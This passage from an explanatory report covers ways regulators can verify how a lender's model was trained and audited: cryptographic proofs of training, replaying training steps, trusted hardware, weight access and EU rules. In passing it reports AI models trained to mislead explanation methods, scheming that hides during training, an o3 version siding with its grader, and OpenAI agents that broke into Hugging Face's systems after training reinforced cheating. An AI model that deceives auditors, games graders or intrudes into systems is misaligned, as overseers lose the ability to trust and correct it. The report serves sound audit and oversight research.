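In a training step, the software compares the model's outputs for a few records with the correct outcomes and moves each weight slightly to reduce the error. Suppose the refused applicant from the first section should have scored 34 instead of 30. If training minimises half the squared error, the step changes each weight by

learning rate × error × feature value

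With a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight for income changes by 0.0001 × 4 × 30 = 0.012, from 0.8 to 0.812. The lender proves that the new weight follows from the old weight, the committed record and the prescribed rule. If its software also shifted some weight from group membership to branch, the new weights would not match the prescribed rule, and the lender could not produce a valid proof. Each step starts with the weights the previous step produced, so the proofs form a chain from the starting weights to the published commitment.

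A trainer who chooses the order of the records can change how the model treats particular inputs in a way no one can detect.

In a second stage, the auditor names a calculation to run on the data and weights, and the lender proves that the result is correct for the same data and weights it used in training. The calculation could be an explanation method, so one commitment could cover both the training and the explanations.

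To get the whole numbers that proof software needs, ZkAudit stores every value as a multiple of a small unit. Training needs a smaller unit than running a finished model does, because a single step may barely change a weight. Rounding also matters. To prove that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the lender shows that

2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 7/4, b is 2 and r is 2, since 14 + 4 = 16 + 2. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rounded down instead, three image networks were about 10 to 11 percentage points less accurate.

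For an image network with 3.5 million weights, proving one training step on one image took between 48 seconds and 5.5 minutes, depending on the precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained the models in full but only estimated what proving the complete runs would cost on rented computers. They estimated that proving the training of an image classifier within 1% of its ordinary accuracy could cost as little as $282, and that an audit of a film recommender requiring two training runs would cost $8,456. At the highest precision, the image classifiers were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than with ordinary training.

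Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against data poisoning. Revealing the architecture suits a regulator who wants to prescribe it anyway. The lack of protection against poisoning is more serious, because the lender still chooses the data.

### How large a model a proof can cover

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as much harder to prove than a model's answers, because training runs for a long time and often involves chance. A run can take millions of steps. The first four rows of the table show the resources that earlier proofs needed, as collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The last row comes from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system also known as VeriLoRA.

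| Model | Weights | What the proof covers | Time for commitments | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | Whole run | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Logistic regression with privacy noise | 41,000 | Whole run | Included | 100 hours |
| Image network (ZkAudit) | 3.5 million | One step | Included | 5.5 minutes |
| Image network (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | One step | 3.6 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
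| Language model | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | 9.2 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

As of late 2026, the largest model for which anyone has proved any training appears to have 13 billion weights. The proof covers one training step on one example and uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If the lender had to repeat the commitments and the proof for every step, 1,000 steps would take about nine days on one graphics processor.

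Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, say that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When they measured the system again with longer inputs, a step for a 13-billion-weight model took 327 seconds. One of them also worked on the original system. They list another fine-tuning system at 17 to 31 seconds per step, but don't give the size of its model.

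The record is much lower for training that changes every weight. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) say earlier work reached tens of millions of weights. They also object that existing proofs cover a fixed-point version of training, not the arithmetic that graphics processors normally perform. A lender can avoid this problem by training in fixed-point arithmetic and deploying the resulting model, as ZkAudit requires.

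Proofs of training are more practical for the smaller models that lenders often use. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier system, Confidential-PROFITT, that proves in minutes that a decision tree's training met a demographic parity requirement. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents proofs of training for XGBoost, a popular program that builds collections of decision trees from tabular data.

Liang and colleagues' system covers models with up to 13 billion weights and is much faster than proving every training step. They estimated that proving the parts they measured would take 131 seconds at 13 billion weights, however long the training took. The owner commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the owner proves how well the model predicts them. This does not prove how the owner trained the model, although the paper's full title calls it a proof of training. A test of this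 kind on real applicants could not distinguish rule A from rule B.

### Recording the training and repeating part of it

An auditor who does not need cryptographic certainty can repeat some or all of the lender's training and compare the results with records the lender kept. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, describe a scheme in which the auditor trains the model again. Both parties store hashes of their weights in a Merkle tree, which combines them into a single hash. If the results differ, they find the step where the runs diverged by repeatedly halving the range of possible steps, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 recorded steps. The auditor needs the lender's data and roughly as much computing power as the lender used.

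Even two honest training runs can differ because of rounding. If a processor rounded every result to a whole number, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice would give 1,000, while adding the two 0.4s first would give 1,001. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a language model with 7 billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2%.

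In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) repeat only about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. During training, their software adds a signed record of each update to a chain. The record contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. The wethe fingerprint of the weights after one update must match the one before the next, so the trainer can't replace the weights in between. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At 2 billion, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

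If k updates break the rules and the auditor's software repeats each with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^k

If an auditor repeats a random 1% of training updates, the chance of repeating at least one improper update is 63% when there are 100 of them and 95% when there are 300. The auditor would miss a single improper update 99% of the time, and in principle one update could replace all the weights. An auditor who relies on random repetition would therefore also need to limit how far a single update can move the weights.

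In the tests, the system almost always detected added, removed or substituted training data in the amounts that poisoning attacks usually need. An older statistical method, which looks for signs that the model has learned the declared data, could not reliably detect additions, because a model can show all those signs and still have trained on other data too. A lender that secretly tunes its model after the declared training would be adding data in this way.

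The fast version of the system relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program. This is a weaker basis for trust than a cryptographic proof, because a dishonest lender would control the machine and have a strong motive to try. Liu and Sharma's security proof instead assumes a cryptographically secure link, which would be slower.

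Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining random checks with zero-knowledge proofs for models with hundreds of billions of weights. The owner would commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure, then publish hashes of intermediate results as training proceeds. A device the auditor controls would record hashes of the traffic between the machines, so the owner could not invent records of a run that never happened. The auditor would pick steps at random, and the owner would repeat them and prove that the results match the records.

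They estimate that the system, which nobody has built, would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about three years away. The design does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, and an owner could use that stage to train a model to write misleading explanations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise proposes repeating random samples of committed records, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

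### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area where a program can run without the machine's owner reading or altering it. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program, and outsiders can check the signature. If the lender trained its model this way, the statement could link the committed weights to a particular training program and dataset. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work that applied the technique to safety tests, so that outsiders could verify which model was tested and under what conditions.

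With secure hardware, the lender would not need a separate proof for each step. Xia and colleagues describe secure hardware as fast, though measurements for complete training runs seem to be scarce. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) favors it over zero-knowledge proofs when the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

The regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the isolated area. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from Intel's secure processors, which would have let them sign false statements. A dishonest lender may also have the chips in its own building, where it can try physical attacks that a remote intruder cannot. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make such chips, and they expect new hardware designed for verification to take six to ten years.

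### What the owner can still choose

Once the regulator has fixed the architecture, loss, settings, starting weights and seed, only the data can change the final weights:

weights = T(data)

A lender that must prove it ran the prescribed training procedure, T, can no longer reward an explanation or adjust a weight directly. It can only change the data, which gives it roughly the power of a data poisoner. This restricts the lender considerably, because in experiments, poisoning data has given much less control over attributions than retraining has.

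The lender supplies all the records, which a broker usually cannot do, and it can run T on as many candidate datasets as it can afford before committing to one. Each choice the regulator leaves open gives it more options to try.

| Choice left to the lender | How the lender could use it | What the regulator could require |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Leave out group membership and keep a proxy for it | A prescribed list of features |
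| Records | Drop cases until the explanations look acceptable | The complete file, with fixed rules for exclusions |
| Architecture and settings | Pick one of many equally accurate models | Choices fixed before the lender commits to its data |
| Starting weights | Start from a model it has already tuned | Random weights or a named public model |
| Seed | Try many seeds in advance | A seed drawn after the commitment |
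| Number of attempts | Train many models and keep the best-looking one | A register of every attempt |

The lender may have little need for poisoning, because it can choose the features. If it deletes the column for group membership, honest training will produce rule B. It may have a good reason to delete the column, since the law often forbids lenders to use group membership. Explanations that name the branch would then be accurate, and the regulator would have to look for the disadvantage to the group in the decisions themselves.

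The number of models a lender trains matters even if it trains each one honestly. Suppose one run in 20 produces a model whose explanations attribute little to group membership. A lender that trains 20 models has a 64% chance of getting at least one like this, and with 60 models the chance is 95%. The lender could then publish a valid proof for that model and never mention the others.

A seed drawn after the commitment helps only if the lender cannot commit again. One version of ZkAudit uses no public random numbers and orders the committed records by a combined hash of all of them. A lender could change a single record, or just the random number that hides it, and get a new order as often as it liked. The regulator should therefore supply the randomness and count how many times the lender commits.

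### Who can vouch for the data

A commitment to the data does not show that the data are true. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that a complete audit also needs proof that the records came from the right database and that the owner converted them correctly for training. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proof fails if the trainer uses a record that the data rules do not allow, exceeds a quota, changes the settings, or skips or reorders updates.

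Someone other than the lender has to vouch for the records. The signatures suggested earlier for credit bureau entries could cover training records too, and applicants could sign their own forms. Repayment histories are harder to verify because the lender keeps them, but the regulator could ask a random sample of borrowers to confirm theirs. If 1% of the histories were false, 300 truthful replies would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false history.

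*ZK-Value* divides roles similarly in a marketplace for training data. Each supplier publishes a commitment to its records. The operator calculates how much each record is worth to the buyer and proves that these values agree with all the commitments, so it cannot substitute other data. Across 12 datasets, producing a proof took seconds to minutes and checking it took less than 4.6 seconds. The system was 12.6 to 68.1 times as fast as specialised alternatives.

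ZK-Value achieves this speed with a scoring method that takes little computation to prove. The method sorts similar records into groups and counts them, instead of measuring the distance between every training record and every test record. Proofs about a whole dataset are therefore already practical for some calculations, but ZK-Value does not prove how anyone trained a model. Its scores come from this grouping, not from the buyer's model.

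A supplier can also sign false records, so an outsider could still poison the data even if every record were signed. The partition defence described earlier, which averages the attributions of models trained on separate parts of the data, could limit the damage. If each model came with a proof of training, the defence's bound would hold against the lender too, provided that others had truthfully vouched for all the remaining records and the lender had used every one of them.

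## What auditors gain from seeing inside the model and its training

Cryptographic proofs let the lender keep its model and data secret, but they are slow for large models and cover only the calculation the parties agreed to prove. A regulator with legal powers could instead demand to look at the model itself. It need not see everything, because several levels of access lie between sending queries and holding a full copy of the model and its history.

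*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of access beyond black-box. Grey-box access gives an auditor some internal information, such as the probabilities behind a decision. White-box access is full access to the finished model, so the auditor can inspect its weights, gradients and internal values as it runs, and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model and how it was developed, including code, documents, training data and the owner's own test results. An auditor with white-box access but no outside-the-box access can see every weight without knowing how the owner arrived at it.

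The table applies this to the lender. Its last three columns are the questions from the first section: whether an explanation came from the deployed model, whether it describes that model faithfully, and whether the model is acceptable.

| What the regulator sees | Came from the deployed model? | Faithful? | Acceptable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family, such as a linear formula | No help | Helps work out what an explanation rules out | Limits how far the parity gap could move after the audit, if the family is simple |
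| Training data | No help | Supplies realistic cases for tests | Reveals false, missing or unrepresentative records |
| Gradients | No help by themselves | Allows exact gradient explanations | Speeds up the search for unfair decisions |
| Weights | Yes, after a match with customers' decisions | Allows any explanation with any settings | Allows unlimited tests that the lender cannot observe |
| Training logs | Link the weights to a declared run | Reveal rewards for particular explanations | Reveal how many models the lender discarded |
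| Staff and documents | Reveal which models and filters handle an application | Reveal why the lender chose its explanation method | Reveal known problems and the lender's response |

The weights help most with the first two questions, but the regulator has to confirm that they belong to the model in use. It can run them on past customers' applications and compare the results with the decision letters. If the deployed model decides 2% of cases differently, 150 randomly chosen letters give a 95% chance of at least one mismatch. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a loan officer who overruled the model, so the regulator would also need the lender's documents.

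The lender's formula is short enough for the regulator to read the weights and see whether the 0.8 multiplies group membership (rule A) or branch (rule B). The regulator could not learn this from any number of decisions about real applicants. The training data would show only that group and branch coincide in every record.

### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue from a review of published research that auditors can find a fault by querying a model, but that no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions about the model. An output filter may also hide what the model would otherwise do, and an owner who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

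Some researchers think explanations based only on querying a model are often unreliable, even when nobody is cheating. Many methods for producing counterfactuals fail to identify which features cause the model's decision.

Many query-based techniques are also slow versions of techniques that use the weights. Estimating a gradient from small changes to the input takes 21 queries for an applicant with 20 features, and 10,001 for an image with 10,000 pixel values. Software with access to the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of open models to create inputs, then trying those inputs on the closed models.

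Most of this evidence is about inputs that make a model fail, and only a small part is about explanations. The advantage of gradients is also clearer for images than for text. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-based attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective.

Their best examples for outside-the-box access come from training data. Researchers who examined widely used image and text collections found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. A regulator could likewise examine a lender's training data and find, for example, that one branch's records include only borrowers who defaulted. Inferring such a fault from the model's decisions would take many queries.

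Casper and colleagues conclude that every audit report should state what access the auditor had. They warn that a weak audit can be worse than none because it may increase unwarranted trust in a system. They also consider fuller access necessary but not sufficient, since auditors may have poor incentives however much they see.

### What the weights leave open

A regulator that holds the weights can recompute the lender's explanations to check whether the lender made them up or took them from another model. But if the lender trained the model to mislead a particular explanation method, the regulator will get the same misleading result. The models in the 2020 attack on LIME and SHAP, for instance, would still mislead both methods, because the deceptive behaviour is in the weights. Nobody can find such behaviour by reading the millions of weights in a large network.

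The weights do make other checks possible. The regulator can compute the exact gradients that tangent-space projection needs. It can also run several explanation methods with many settings, without the lender seeing which ones. Querying the model takes almost no resources, although the locality bounds would still require a large sample of real applicants.

The auditor can also search for unfair decisions more efficiently than by testing random pairs of applications. Gradients can be used to look for realistic applicants close to the boundary between approval and refusal, where a small effect of sex is most likely to reverse the decision.

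The regulator can also examine the values inside the network. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can determine from the chatbot's internal values whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against such adaptation than any set of sample conversations. The same reasoning applies to a lender's network, because a decision computed from internal values cannot depend on information they do not contain.

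Even if a classifier can recover group membership from the network's internal values, the network may not use it, since income and debt alone may be enough to guess an applicant's group. If the classifier fails, the regulator may have chosen a poor one. Casper and colleagues describe these methods as imperfect and still under development.

Auditors can also train a copy of the model further. Developers often train a language model to suppress a harmful ability, and several studies found that training on a few new examples can bring it back. A regulator could try this on a lender's language model that never mentions religion in its explanations, to see whether a little more training makes it do so. The result would be hard to interpret, because the new examples might teach the model to mention religion even where it had no effect on the decision.

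None of these checks reveals whether the lender intended the model to mislead, because an honest lender that arrived at rule B by chance would have a model with the same weights.

### Safeguards for the owner's secrets

Owners object that each person given access could leak the model's weights or trade secrets about how it was trained. A rival who obtained the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and a thief could misuse a model with dangerous abilities. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. They add that owners may also fear lawsuits or damage to their reputation if an auditor finds something wrong, though these fears don't justify keeping a regulator out.

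One safeguard is a supervised interface. The auditor writes a test, the owner's servers run it on the real model, and the auditor receives only the results. The auditor can develop the test on a mock model with invented data. Such interfaces are hard to design, because harmless-looking results can reveal the weights. Suppose an interface returned each weight multiplied by the value it acts on. For the refused applicant's debt of 14, it would return −14, and the auditor could divide by 14 to recover the weight of −1 in the lender's formula. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

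A secure room on the owner's premises gives auditors more freedom because they can work with the weights directly, though they cannot take them away. More than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts, professional standards and conflict-of-interest laws. Casper and colleagues argue that, under similar rules, auditors need not pose a greater risk than the owner's employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

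The right safeguard for an owner's secrets depends on the kind of information. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as an unusual training method. An owner can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy out. Technical measures can't stop an auditor from remembering a few sentences, so the owner has to rely on a confidentiality agreement for those.

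Auditors also need secrecy, because an owner who sees the test questions can prepare for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026 inside a trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave. Google supplied encrypted weights and AVERI supplied encrypted questions. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, and neither saw what the other had supplied.

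The protection had gaps because Google could not make all of its code available for inspection, and its own services signed and checked the hardware's record of what had run. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The model was also small enough to fit on a single graphics processor, unlike the largest models.

AVERI still saw only answers, so this was a black-box audit in Casper and colleagues' terms. But the design hides the audit queries from the model's owner, so a lender could not recognise them and tailor its replies. The regulator would still have to establish that the weights in the enclave are the ones used to make decisions about customers. If the parties approved an explanation method as part of the code, the enclave could also compute explanations without showing the regulator any weights.

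### Relying on what the owner discloses

More disclosure can also give the owner more ways to deceive. In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2026) accept that audits by query alone are inefficient and easy to manipulate. But such audits work on any model, whereas an audit that uses inside information has to fit a particular model and may be out of date when the owner changes it. It also depends on that information being true, and the owner can falsify anything it supplies.

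Suppose the lender tells the regulator that it uses a linear formula with three features. If the lender returns scores, the regulator can recover the formula from four applications and then calculate every explanation and the demographic parity gap without another query. Suppose the lender's software also subtracts 10 points from members of group b who owe more than 20,000 euros, and that these applicants make up 5% of the total. If none of the four applications comes from them, the regulator will recover the declared formula perfectly but get their explanations wrong.

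Checking the scores of about 60 randomly chosen customers would give the regulator a 95% chance of exposing the extra rule. This takes little work compared with an audit that assumes nothing about the model, so the disclosure still saves effort as long as the regulator tests it. In their work on hard-to-audit models, Godinot and colleagues showed that this saving largely disappears for very flexible models.

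Disclosed data are harder to check than a disclosed formula. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a proof that a platform can publish selected records that pass a fairness test and that an auditor can't tell from an honest sample, even if the auditor knows the distribution of the full data. They conclude that auditors should assume as little as possible about the model, and that any assumptions they do make must be verified by outside means, such as a legal power to take data directly from the owner's servers.

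Casper and colleagues ask for more access, while Le Merrer and Trédan want fewer assumptions. An auditor can sometimes meet both demands, because some kinds of access don't require trusting the model's owner. A regulator that copies the weights from the server that handles applications gains access without taking the lender's word for anything. But if it receives a file labelled "training data", it has to assume that the lender used that file, unless it can repeat part of the training or obtain a proof that the lender did.

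### Following the training run

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposed in July 2026 that outsiders examine how companies train their most advanced models. It is concerned about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo argues that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and disappear before the final version, either because the model learns to hide them or because further training removes the visible symptoms. Auditors who test only the finished model would then miss them.

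The proposal has three parts. They require different skills, and in some respects each requires more trust than the last. In a checkpoint evaluation, the auditor tests versions of the model that the developer saved during training. In a data inspection, the auditor examines the examples, tasks and scoring rules used in training. In a process review, the developer reports every change it made during the training run and what prompted each one.

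Each part of this would help the regulator investigate a lender that retrains its model to look acceptable, although Apollo did not design it for explanations of loan decisions. Suppose the version saved after 8,000 steps attributes −0.4 to group membership for an applicant from group b, and the version saved after 9,000 steps attributes −0.4 to branch, although both make the same decisions. The regulator would then know to examine the training between those two versions. Apollo suggests starting with the training data between two neighbouring versions that behave very differently, so that the developer reveals little else.

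If the lender uses a language model, a data inspection could turn up sample explanations from which someone had removed every mention of religion. A process review could uncover a subtler problem, in which the lender adds a few better examples to the training data whenever it sees an embarrassing explanation. Each correction may be reasonable, but after enough rounds the lender has in effect trained the model to write explanations that do not embarrass the lender. Apollo makes this argument about models' written reasoning and considers repeated clean-up hard to distinguish from training directly against the reasoning.

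Some evidence suggests that saved versions differ in ways that matter. MINT Research reports on a test of OpenAI's o3 model in which Apollo taught different versions that the grader and the developer wanted different things. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader 87% of the time and an earlier one 40%. The proposal is otherwise untested. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also has an interest in the adoption of such assessments because it intends to carry them out.

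Even auditors who work inside a company may not see its training. In August 2026, three outside researchers published an investigation of how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' communications from about 1,300 transcripts. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI studied that itself and found that a training run had reinforced increasingly complex cheating.

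### What auditors could demand in December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors are to "monitor model safety", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise does not specify access to training or weights. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

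The companies also hire the auditors. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a rule that companies may pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. Qualified auditors may be scarce as well. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the field lacked technical standards.

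The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the evaluators would test models before the company used or released them, and the government could limit the growth of capabilities or of the resources that go into development. Enforcing such limits would be difficult without some view of training, but neither that account nor the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions a right to inspect training data or logs. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law.

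Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier, more explicit bill, under which developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request or pay at least $1 million a day. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require yearly outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. MINT Research also cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

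All of these concern the makers of advanced general-purpose models. In Europe, a lender's scoring model comes under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in July 2026. The rules now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

Article 74 of the Act gives the authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. The documentation must describe how the owner trained the system and what the owner designed it to optimise. The authorities can demand source code only if it is necessary and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. The article does not mention training logs, saved versions or weights. An annex lets certification bodies examine a trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but lenders assess their own credit-scoring systems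 instead of going through such a body.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The lender must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require a particular explanation method or a test of accuracy, so a lender could choose whichever honest-looking explanation suited it.

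It is unclear whether applicants can already use this right. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, most of which has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system, so a lender could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain.
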